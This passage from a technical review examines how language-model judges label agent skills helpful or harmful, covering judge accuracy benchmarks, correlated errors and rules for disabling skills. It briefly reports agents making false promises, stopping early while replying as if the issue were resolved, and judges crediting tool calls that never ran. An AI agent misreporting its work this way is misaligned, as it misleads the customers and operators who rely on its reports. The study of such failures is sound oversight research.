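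The label should also specify which part of the task it covers. In one of HiSME's test conversations, the user asks the agent to lock a car's doors, start the engine, check the tyre pressure, find a tyre shop and then send someone a message. The brake skill concerns only the engine. If the agent starts the engine correctly but sends the wrong message, the whole task fails, and a judge that ignores scope might label the brake skill harmful. HiSME's labels have a field for scope, partly to avoid this. But a narrow scope can hide harm elsewhere, for example if the text of the brake skill distracts the agent while it is writing the message. It is safer for the judge to credit a skill only within its scope but report any harm it does anywhere in the trace.

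### Evidence and uncertainty

A label is easier to check if the judge must quote the trace. The judge in *Skill-Use* must support its answer with concrete evidence in at most 25 words, and must ignore the agent's account of its intentions. Liu and colleagues also ask the judge to explain how the agent used each passage of the skill that the judge cites. A program can confirm that a quoted passage exists, which catches invented evidence. A genuine quote shows that something happened, but it doesn't establish that the skill caused it.

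The order of the verdict and the evidence also matters. In *Skill-Use*, the judge answers yes or no on the first line and gives its evidence on the second. Unless the model has reasoned beforehand, it may just look for support for the answer it has already given. Han and colleagues had their judge write a plan of what to check, then a log of what it found, then the verdict.

ACE's tags have no option for "uncertain", so a neutral tag can mean either that an entry made no difference or that the Reflector couldn't determine its effect. Repeated evidence that a skill makes no difference is a reason to remove it and free up space in the prompt, while a lack of evidence is a reason to run a test. Cho and Park told their human annotators to choose "unclear" rather than force a narrower label, and to rate their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 5. If a judge chooses "uncertain" whenever a trace is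 long or complicated, the remaining labels will mainly describe the simple cases. An operator can check for this by tracking the share of uncertain labels for each type of task.

The papers agree less about which model should be the judge. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the judge. ACE did this so that a stronger model could not pass its knowledge to a weaker one. *MASkills* used GPT-5.1 to criticise much smaller models. *Skill-Use* used one outside judge for all agents, to avoid favouring a model from the judge's own family. The choice of judge made little difference on FiNER with the correct answers visible, where ACE scored 76.6% with the weakest of three Reflectors and 78.5% with the strongest.

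### Wording the question

Even with a careful design, a label from a single trace is a plausible account of one attempt, not a measured effect, because the judge has to infer what would have happened without the skill. The exact question therefore matters, since "Did the skill change the result?" and "Did the skill raise the chance of success?" can have different correct answers.

In the earlier example, a skill raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% and never spoils an attempt that would have passed. In 100 attempts with the skill, 90 pass, and 60 of those would have passed anyway. If the traces don't show which 60, then for any given pass, the skill probably didn't change the result. A judge that is asked whether it did, and always gives the more likely answer, would never label this skill helpful, although it adds 30 percentage points to the success rate. If the judge is asked instead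 whether the skill raised the chance of success, the correct answer is "yes" for all 100 attempts, including the ten failures.

One solution is to ask for a number as well as a label. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ passed and 0 if it failed, and let $q_i$ be the judge's estimate of the chance that the attempt would have passed without the skill. The average credit over $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - q_i).$$

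In the example, a well-informed judge would set $q_i$ to 2/3 for each pass and 0 for each failure. Each of the 90 passes then scores 1/3 and each failure scores 0, for a total of 30, or 0.30 per attempt, which is the skill's true effect. The individual estimates need not be exact, but they must be right on average, and the only way to check this is to run the agent without the skill. If the judge overestimates the agent's unaided success rate by 20 points, the skill will appear to add only 10 points instead of 30.

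### An example prompt and output

The following prompt, written for this reference, uses a single call and shows the model the outcome. The trace, the test result and the text of the supplied skills come before the prompt.

```text
For each skill that the agent was given, answer in this order.

1. Quote the instruction in the skill that the agent followed, and the
   step in the trace where it did so. If there is none, write null.
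   Ignore the agent's own explanation of why it acted.
2. Name the part of the task that the skill concerns. Also report any
   harm that the skill may have done elsewhere.
3. State what the agent would probably have done without the skill.
4. Estimate the chance, from 0 to 1, that this attempt would have
   passed without the skill.
5. Choose a label:
   helpful    it probably raised the chance of success
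   harmful    it probably lowered it, including by distraction
   neutral    there is evidence that it made little difference
   uncertain  the trace does not support any of these

A pass does not show that a skill helped. A failure does not show that
it did harm. Finally, name any cause of the result that no skill explains.
```

For the logged attempt at the stock-trading task, the output might be:

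```json
{
  "skills": [
    {"id": "order-lookup",
     "skill_quote": "use the number that the order has just returned",
     "trace_quote": "get_order_details(order_id=4471)", "step": 10,
     "scope": "looking up the latest order", "harm_elsewhere": null,
     "without_skill": "The number was visible at step 8, so the agent would probably have used it anyway.",
     "chance_without": 0.85,
     "label": "helpful"},
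    {"id": "watchlist-edit",
     "skill_quote": null, "trace_quote": null, "step": null,
     "scope": "removing a stock", "harm_elsewhere": null,
     "without_skill": "The agent opened the skill but followed none of it.",
     "chance_without": 1.0,
     "label": "neutral"}
  ],
  "unexplained": "The agent checked the share price without a skill for it."
}
```

The judge labels the order-lookup skill helpful, but the formula credits it with only 0.15 of a success because the judge also rates the agent likely to have succeeded without it. A system that stores only the label loses this difference. Before storing anything, the software should check that both quotes exist and that the output covers exactly the skills the agent had. For example, it should reject a label for the price-check skill, which the system withheld from this attempt.

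## How accurate language-model judges are on agent traces

In the example output, the judge estimated that the agent had an 85% chance of success without the order-lookup skill. How much to trust such an estimate depends on how accurate judges are, but researchers have mostly tested them on easier questions, such as whether an attempt passed or which step went wrong. A judge that answers these badly will probably assign credit badly too, but even an accurate one may still do so, because none of these questions requires it to work out what would have happened without the skill.

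The results also date quickly. Some studies from the second half of 2026 tested judges that were already one or two years old.

### Verdicts compared with test results

*SkillTV-Bench*, which Han and colleagues published in August 2026, is close to credit labelling because its judges read traces of agents that had skills. Han and colleagues started with 1,274 attempts at 85 *SkillsBench* tasks. They removed very long traces, and then every task on which the remaining attempts had all passed or all failed, which left 681 attempts at 50 tasks. They condensed each trace into a uniform list of steps and gave the judge that list, the task's instructions, the skills the agent had, and the files it produced, but not the test results.

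The evaluation of the judges covered 203 attempts at 14 of the tasks. Only 47 of those attempts had passed. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Passes accepted (of 47) | Failures accepted (of 156) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 80 | 48.3% | 0.478 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 124 | 37.0% | 0.560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40 | 106 | 44.3% | 0.586 |
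| Majority vote of these three | 40 | 109 | 42.9% | 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric for each task | 31 | 93 | 46.3% | 0.532 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent with tools | 38 | 105 | 43.8% | 0.568 |
| The same agent with a refined guide | 34 | 71 | 58.6% | 0.634 |

A program that always answered "fail" would have been right 77% of the time, more often than any of these judges, although its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. GPT-5.2 accepted 47% of the passing attempts and 51% of the failing ones, so its verdicts were no better than guessing. These cases are probably harder than ordinary ones, because Han and colleagues excluded tasks where every attempt had the same result.

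Letting the judge open files and run tools made little difference by itself. A written guide helped more. It sets out the sequence of plan, log and verdict described in the previous section and includes notes on common agent failures. Han and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the guide using cases the judge had got wrong. Accuracy rose from 43.8% without a guide to 50.8% with the first version and 58.6% with the fourth. The judge accepted 34 fewer failed runs but also four fewer successful ones. It did not improve on office work or robotics.

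The study doesn't establish whether seeing the skills helped, because every judge saw them. Han and colleagues argue that judges learn from a skill's text what evidence to look for. That is plausible, but the text might also lead a judge to accept a failed attempt because the agent followed the recommended procedure. Testing this would require also running the judges without showing them the skills.

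Even a weak judge can help choose among several attempts. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time on average. Han and colleagues drew ten attempts at a task and picked one at random from those a judge had accepted. The success rate of the picked attempts was 45.5% with the judge that had the refined guide and 22.3% with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

### Verdicts compared with planted faults

Another approach is to change one thing in a correct run, so that the fault is known exactly. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly. Changing one thing at a time in those runs produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault. The judges read these and 100 correct runs.

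The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, which Mohammadi ran in August 2026. Given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs. That figure overstates how many faults it detected. For four of the six fault types, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the judge could not have detected the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

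Mohammadi therefore reports *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of matching correct runs that it flags. This was zero for the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, and only 0.16 for all six types together. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October with the same inputs but newer software for running the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults in those four types, and discrimination was still zero. A judge's flag rate can therefore change considerably while its ability to detect faults stays the same.

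The same model did much better when it saw all the steps and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the extra information. When the judge saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, its paired discrimination on those faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69, and it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

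Even when it checked every step, the judge missed most of the false promises added to final messages, catching only nine in 50 runs. Eight of those nine runs contained the same sentence about a voucher. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it had a detection rate of 99% but could not tell faulty runs from correct ones.

Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk itself for 60 conversations. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, and in every one the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if the issue was resolved. The sample is small, and the same model was both agent and judge, but the gap is a reason to distrust detection rates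 that come only from planted faults.

Credit labels need a similar baseline. If a judge labels a useful skill helpful in 60% of attempts, that figure means little without knowing how often the judge gives the same label to a skill with no effect.

### Blame for a failure

Labelling a skill harmful is a way of explaining a failure. The nearest well-studied task is failure attribution, in which a judge reads a failed run and names the step or agent responsible. Many of its benchmarks also rely on planted errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) examined whether a program could find those errors without understanding the run.

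The Who&When Pro benchmark plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by the words in it, without seeing the task or any other step. On 311 runs of an agent called ALFAgent, it picked the faulty step every time. On 3,276 runs of another agent system, smolagents, it was right 95.2% of the time using only the agent's reasoning. In 310 of the ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, so a program could find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning.

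In the ALFAgent runs, the reasoning stops at the error, which gives away the faulty step. How much this raises a judge's accuracy depends on whether the judge was trained on the benchmark. Without such training, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so neither had relied much on the giveaway. Small Qwen models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7% on the original runs, but lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change. A judge trained for failure attribution can therefore get a near-perfect benchmark score and still be close to useless on an operator's own traces.

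A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with agents' own failures. The judge has to name the first turn that went wrong. The table shows how many cases each method got right.

| | Planted errors (of 108) | Natural failures (of 55) | All (of 163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one turn at a time | 71 | 11 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 | 30 | 99 |

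The classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the mix of natural failures and failures with planted errors. On natural failures, which are what an operator's logs contain, both language models found the right turn 55% of the time and the classifier 20%. All the coding failures had planted errors, so the type of task may explain part of the gap.

These scores assume that each failure has one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) questions that assumption. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs from teams of agents, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who accepts that they began by writing code. The paper's benchmark keeps all the marked steps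 and ranks them by how many experts chose each one.

In and colleagues report that language models, when sampled several times, name many of the steps that experts named. They argue that models scored near random on earlier benchmarks because those accept only one answer. The objection is fair, and Xu and Gao list the same weakness in their own audit, which marks a judge wrong for naming a different but valid step. However, accepting several answers also makes guessing easier, especially if the judge may answer several times. Xu and Gao show this effect on a third benchmark, Aegis, where the judge must name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, a rule that names every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 20.7%.

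A skill's effect has a definite value for a given agent and set of tasks, and you can estimate it by rerunning the tasks without the skill. Judging which step "caused" a failure is more subjective, because it depends partly on what the analyst thinks the agent should have done.

### Verdicts compared with human labels

The newest judges that have been compared in detail with people are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. People labelled every step of an agent's attempt with the subgoal it was for, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

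The scores below are macro-F1, where 100 is perfect. F1 combines the share of true cases that a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers. Both models used their highest reasoning setting.

| Question about the step | Human | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
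| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

Both models come close to people at recognising a completed subgoal, which suggests that judges have become good at recording what happened. They are much worse at judging progress, which is closer to credit because it concerns whether a step contributed. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress is partly subjective. If an edit adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can defend either answer, though people faced the same ambiguity and still scored 94.1.

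The choice of model also matters more for judging progress than for judging completion. Luna and Sol differed by only one point on completed subgoals, but Luna was 22 points worse on progress. Judging the whole benchmark cost about $15 with Luna and $250 with Sol, so an operator who compared them only on completed subgoals would choose Luna.

The low scores on feasibility are also a problem for credit assignment. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while GPT-5.6-Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and only 5.1% with the most reasoning. A judge that marks too few cases as infeasible is likely to blame the agent or one of its skills for a failure that neither could have prevented.

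An automatic quality check did far worse on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) compared the check with careful human review of conversations that a test program had generated. The check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found in one batch, and none of the 23 defects that people confirmed in another batch of 100 conversations.

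Most of this was due to the design of the evaluation rather than poor judgement by the language model, which the paper doesn't name. The check did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The judge could score the agent only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, so no score covered a wrong item in the cart or an order placed without confirmation. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the notes were correct, so the study shows that the judge often reported suspected problems, but not how accurate it was.

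Some of the defects were hard to see in any single message. In one test, the user mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. To assess the agent's response, a judge has to know what was already in the cart. Harm from a skill can also be spread across a trace, with the instruction at one step and its consequence many steps later.

### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

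Human labels are expensive, so many evaluations compare one judge with another. *Cohen's kappa* is a common measure of how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two people independently looked for defects in 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. But most conversations had no defect, so two people who flagged 15 and 9 at random would agree about 74% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect, so even careful human review is an imperfect standard.

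Two judges can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose 100 attempts include a skill that has no effect, and 70 of them pass. If both judges label the skill helpful after every pass and harmful after every failure, their kappa is 1, but all 200 of their labels are wrong.

Judges seem to share errors. On *SkillTV-Bench*, the majority vote of three models from different companies was slightly worse than the best of the three. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B judge each run three times and took the majority verdict, which missed 42 of the 50 false promises. All three verdicts missed 32 of those 42.

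A second judge is more useful if it reviews specific suspicions and people check the result. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, alone or with automatic checks, to score 4,096 runs of various agents. Fixed rules then flagged 182 positive scores with little evidence of work behind them, based on signs such as missing tool calls or files. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed these and found 143 unsupported.

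| What had received credit | Scores |
|---|---|
| An agent that repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| Answer information in the grading rubric, which the judge mistook for the agent's output | 26 |
| Text that looked like a tool call but never ran | 20 |
| Incomplete or malformed output | 7 |
| A run that had timed out | 4 |

These 143 errors make up 3.5% of the scores, but the true error rate is probably higher because the second judge did not review positive scores that the rules had passed or look for scores that were too low. Most of the errors (124) involved open models that ran locally with a limited context. To check the method, Liu and colleagues had human experts score 100 runs from 0 to 1. The first judge's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.098, and the corrected scores by 0.049.

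*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested a judge's labels by acting on them. In the study, six models rewrote expert skills 30 times without feedback, which lowered pass rates on *SkillsBench* by 14.6 points on average. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna compare the original and final versions and label each item, such as a paragraph or a block of code, as kept or lost. Its labels showed that the models had mostly dropped content they would not have written themselves. GPT-6.1-Sol found the same pattern on a sample of 20 tasks. The difference in losses between that content and the rest was 49.5 points according to GPT-5.6-Luna and 52.5 according to GPT-6.1-Sol.

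This agreement does not rule out a shared error, such as treating an item as lost when a model had only reworded it. But Guo and colleagues restored the lost items and reran the agents. Restoring the content that the models would not have written recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, and restoring the other lost content recovered 4.4. If most of these items had been wrongly labelled as lost, restoring them should have made little difference, so the experiment supports the labels as a group, though not each one individually.

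### Errors that matter most for credit

A judge that knows whether an attempt passed may let the result influence how it labels the skill. None of these studies measures this error directly, but an operator can check for it by comparing the judge's labels on passed and failed attempts at the same task. Whether a skill raises the chance of success on a task doesn't change between attempts made under the same conditions. If a judge labels the skill helpful in 80% of the passes and 20% of the failures, its labels therefore mostly reflect the result. Collecting more labels does not average out this error.

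A judge can also credit the agent with something that appears only in other text the judge sees. In one *OmniStepBench* case, an agent had to find unusual values in a table and answered that there were none. The judge credited it with finding two, which were in the reference answer. A credit judge sees the text of each skill, so it could make the same mistake by treating a step the skill recommends as one the agent took.

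A judge can also mistake a stated intention for a completed action. In another *OmniStepBench* task, the agent had to find out which disease killed a book's author and write the answer to a file. The agent produced the right answer inside text that looked like a command to write the file, but the command never ran, and the judge still gave full marks. Checking that a quotation appears in the trace would not have caught this, because the text was there. The software should also check that the quoted action appears in the log as a real tool call and that the call returned a result.

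Harm is harder to detect when a skill causes an agent to leave something out. For example, if a skill's instructions are to finish as soon as the agent has an answer, the agent might skip a necessary check. A judge that has to quote the harmful step will have nothing to quote and may label the skill neutral. Even when Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected that an agent had stopped too early, it often cited a step that did not exist, perhaps to refer to the missing action.

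A list of required steps helps detect omissions, but agents often have more than one valid way to do a task. Mohammadi tested a rule that required a particular order of tool calls. It caught all 50 planted uses of the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real conversations that the other rules had passed.

### Credit labels have hardly been tested

None of these eight studies compares helpful, harmful and neutral labels with the measured effects of skills. Systems that use such labels, including HiSME and ACE, report results only for the library as a whole.

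A few studies come close to testing how accurately a model judges skills. *Skill-Use* compared its scores for following a skill with runs without the skill library, and Cho and Park had a model look for the causes of 85 failures that occurred after retrieval. Xu and Gao mention DoVer, a method that tests an explanation of a failure by changing the blamed step and rerunning the task. This is the right kind of test, but it applies to steps rather than skills.

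The published accuracy figures don't show how often credit labels are wrong. Judges on *SkillTV-Bench* had to work out whether an attempt had passed, which a credit judge can be told. A credit judge then has to estimate how the attempt would have gone without the skill, and a high score for recognising completed subgoals is only weak evidence that it can do so. An operator who needs an error rate for credit labels, or wants to correct for one, has to measure it with their own judge, agent and tasks.

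## Adding up labels and deciding which skills to disable

A single credit label is weak evidence, so systems that use labels usually count several before acting. This reduces the effect of errors that vary randomly between traces, but not of errors that the judge repeats. Once a system disables a skill, it also stops collecting the evidence that could reverse the decision.

### HiSME's rule

Li and colleagues run HiSME's filter after every five training tasks. For each skill, it counts the harmful labels $h$ and the helpful labels $p$ in the current maintenance window, and disables the skill if

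$$h \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad p < \tau_p.$$

They give no values for the two thresholds, but they describe the typical target as a skill with explicit evidence of harm and no evidence of help, which corresponds to $\tau_p = 1$.

Harmful labels can trigger the filter, while helpful labels can only block it. If $\tau_p = 1$, one helpful label protects a skill from any number of harmful ones in the same window. This makes sense if a skill that helps on some tasks and harms on others should be given a narrower condition, as HiSME did with the order-lookup skill, rather than disabled. Neutral labels don't count, so a skill that never makes a difference stays in the library and keeps taking up space in prompts. For the same reason, two harmful labels count the same after three exposures as after thirty.

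Restarting the counts after each rewrite keeps them tied to the current text. However, a good skill then loses its protection after a minor edit, and a bad one can avoid the filter if the system keeps rewriting it before its harmful labels reach the threshold. HiSME records which earlier version each new one came from, so an operator could carry over the old counts at a reduced weight when an edit is small.

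### How often the rule disables a useful skill

Suppose that a judge labels a useful skill helpful in 15% of exposures, harmful in 10% and neutral in 75%. The skill has ten exposures per window, and the system disables it if it gets at least two harmful labels and no helpful one. The chance of this is the chance of no helpful label, minus the chances of no helpful label with zero or one harmful label:

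$$0.85^{10} - 0.75^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.75^{9} \approx 0.065.$$

That is a 6.5% chance of disabling the skill in each window. Over ten independent windows (100 exposures), the chance of disabling it at least once is $1 - (1 - 0.065)^{10}$, or about 49%, even though the judge labels the skill helpful more often than harmful.

Stricter rules reduce this risk but also catch fewer harmful skills. The table adds a harmful skill with the rates reversed, labelled harmful in 15% of exposures and helpful in 10%. Every rule in the table also requires that the window contain no helpful label.

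| Exposures per window | Harmful labels needed | Useful skill disabled, per window | Useful skill disabled within 100 exposures | Harmful skill disabled within 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.5% | 49% | 86% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.0% | 19% | 56% |
| 20 | 2 | 2.7% | 13% | 43% |
| 20 | 3 | 1.6% | 8% | 35% |

These rules waste evidence because they evaluate each window without the labels from earlier ones. An operator could instead wait for all 100 exposures and disable the skill if it has more harmful labels than helpful ones. This disables the useful skill about 13% of the time, the same as the third rule in the table, and disables the harmful skill about 82% of the time instead of 43%, but the harmful skill stays active for all 100 exposures.

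Requiring a minimum number of exposures before any decision also helps, but more with some rules than others. Suppose the system never clears its counts and checks them after each label. It then disables the useful skill if two harmful labels arrive before the first helpful one. Since 40% of that skill's non-neutral labels are harmful, the chance of this is 0.4 squared, or 16%. Requiring at least 20 exposures cuts it to about 3%. But it also cuts the chance of ever disabling the harmful skill from 36% to about 11%, because a single helpful label during the wait permanently prevents the system from disabling that skill. A minimum wait therefore works better with a comparison of totals.

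### Errors that more labels do not remove

All of these figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the 10% rate of harmful labels is an average over 100 useful skills. The judge labels 80 of them harmful in 5% of exposures and the other 20 in 30%, perhaps because it is biased against their style. All 100 skills are still labelled helpful in 15% of exposures. If every skill had the 10% rate, comparing totals after 1,000 exposures would disable fewer than one useful skill in a thousand. With the uneven rates, the same comparison would disable practically all of the 20, and collecting more labels would make that more certain.

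*CyclicJudge* (2026) expresses the same point as a formula for the variance of an average score. Adding tasks and attempts shrinks the terms for random noise but not the term for judge bias, which depends only on the number of judges (one in HiSME).

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If $k$ votes have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

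$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the task is much simpler than reading a trace, so the exact figure may not carry over to credit labels. The formula does, and it also applies to one judge that labels the same skill many times. If the errors in those labels have a correlation of just 0.1, then 100 labels are worth about nine independent ones.

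Two other studies found the same dependence. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), predictions that treated repeated votes as independent missed the actual accuracy of a majority vote by a median of 7.8 points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another. Correcting for correlated errors reduced the misses to 0.8 and 0.4 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a specialised judging model had confidently got wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

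Task difficulty can produce repeated errors too. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory that periodically turns groups of failures into short rules and deletes the original records. It raised average performance by 7.6 to 11.9 points in three settings. But in one long conversation where the agent got 35% of the questions wrong anyway, the system deleted 43% of its memory and scored 19.5 points lower than the version without pruning. Chauhan and colleagues blame their assumption that a memory involved in a failure had caused it, which is wrong when the task is simply hard. A judge that tends to label skills harmful after failures would make the same mistake, most often with the skills that agents need for hard tasks.

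### A disabled skill leaves no further evidence

HiSME never retrieves a disabled skill, so a useful skill that is wrongly disabled gets no new labels and stays disabled. A harmful skill that is wrongly kept still gets new labels, and the filter may disable it later.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. A learner that avoids options with bad estimates keeps trying the options it overestimates, so it corrects those estimates but not its underestimates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if the learner still tries the disfavoured option, but less often. Ranking a doubtful skill lower in retrieval is gentler than disabling it, but the library's estimates will still be too pessimistic on average.

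The simplest remedy is to make disabling reversible. *SkillBrew* removes skills permanently, even though its judge is given reruns without the skill. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) keeps retired skills as inactive drafts that it can revise and evaluate again, and imposes a waiting period on candidates that are repeatedly rejected. *Beyond Gain* (2026) bases retirement on measured performance and also recommends making retirement reversible.

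A system that can re-enable skills still needs evidence for doing so, and occasional retrials can provide it. Suppose the system supplies a disabled skill in a random 5% of the tasks for which it would have retrieved that skill had it been enabled. After 200 such tasks, it will have retried the skill about ten times. If the skill lowers the chance of success by 10 points, the retrials will cause about one extra failure. The operator should look at the outcomes of the retrials as well as the labels, because the same judge may well repeat its earlier error. Since the retrials are chosen at random, the operator can fairly compare their outcomes with those of the tasks where the system withheld the skill.

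New skills need protection from removal because their early failures may be due to chance. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), a skill starts on probation and becomes active once its success rate passes a threshold after enough uses. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blocks every kind of removal until there is a minimum amount of evidence about a skill, even if its early estimates are bad. After that, a skill removed as harmful can never return.

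*OpenKAGE* (2026) shows why such protection matters. Its agents maintain their own skills and are told that a skill with only failures "has a bug, not bad luck". If an agent fails 40% of its tasks regardless, a skill with no effect has a 6% chance of failing on all of its first three uses. In a library of 50 new skills, about three would look broken by chance alone. The damage is limited because the agents first try to rewrite such a skill, and demote it only if they cannot fix it.

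### The evidence for HiSME's filter

Li and colleagues tested the filter by removing it. The share of valid results on the held-out tasks fell from 0.780 to 0.735, which fits 39 passes in 50 tasks and 36 in 49. The filter may help, but this experiment can't establish that it does. The drop of 4.5 points is a difference of about three tasks, and its standard error is nearly 9 points. Scores for the same system also vary by more than 4.5 points between runs. In the main results, the full system averaged 0.800 over three runs with a spread of 0.053. The version that does not learn rules for its own maintenance averaged 0.760 there but scored only 0.694 in the ablation.

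The filter also had the smallest apparent effect of the four components that Li and colleagues removed one at a time. Removing the refiner lowered the score by 8.6 points, and removing the component that looks for patterns shared by several traces lowered it by 24. Even a large effect for the filter would not have shown that the labels were accurate, because a smaller library can work better whichever skills the system drops. A better test would compare the filter with one that disables the same number of skills at random.

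The judge's labels became more favourable during training, but they can't settle the question either, because the same judge guided changes to the library. If it consistently labels a useful skill as harmful, disabling that skill makes the labels more favourable overall but the agent worse. Li and colleagues list incorrect credit assignment as a limitation but do not estimate how often it leads to such mistakes.

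### Checks between the label and the library

HiSME requires a rewritten skill to pass tests before release, but it disables skills based on the counts alone. Other systems require more checks before a model's judgment can change the library.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches a checklist to each skill. The checklist covers when the skill applies and what behaviour a program can look for in a trace. If a trace satisfies the checklist but the task fails, or the trace fails the checklist but the task succeeds, a language model may propose a revision. The system then tests the old and new checklists on recorded traces and accepts the revision only if the new one predicts the outcomes at least as well on three measures, including how often it rejects a successful attempt. Ma and colleagues note that a mismatch does not establish that any particular skill caused the result.

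Skill-V also has a language-model judge, but it decides before a task whether each retrieved skill applies. The system drops a skill only if the judge calls it inapplicable with a confidence of at least 0.8. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Skill-V succeeded 95.3% of the time with this judge and 89.1% without it. Those figures are consistent with 61 and 57 successes in a batch of 64, a gap of four tasks. Because the judge doesn't assign credit labels, this result is not evidence that such labels are accurate. Rejecting skills per task is an alternative to disabling them, since a skill rejected for one task remains available for the next.

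Without the check on revisions, success fell to 75.0%. The system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and nine of them made a checklist worse on at least one measure. The library's share of the 20-point drop is unclear because Skill-V trains the agent's own model at the same time. The fully trained agent scored 89.0% with the initial skills, while a version trained with a library that never changed scored 73.4%, so differences in training can produce gaps of this size. The check replays old traces without rerunning the agent, so it can show that a checklist fits past outcomes but not that the revised skill improves future ones.

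Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, keep a model's opinion of a skill separate from its results. Each skill has a confidence score, which a model raises or lowers by one after reading traces, and a utility score $u$, which follows the average reward $\bar r$ on tasks where the system retrieved the skill:

$$u \leftarrow 0.6\,u + 0.4\,\bar r.$$

The system retires a skill if its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence drops to zero. Separate scores let an operator see when the two kinds of evidence disagree. In practice, the votes probably decide most retirements, because a skill with a utility of 0.44 would need five updates in a row with no reward to fall below 0.05. In the one run that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, all three retired skills had dropped to zero confidence.

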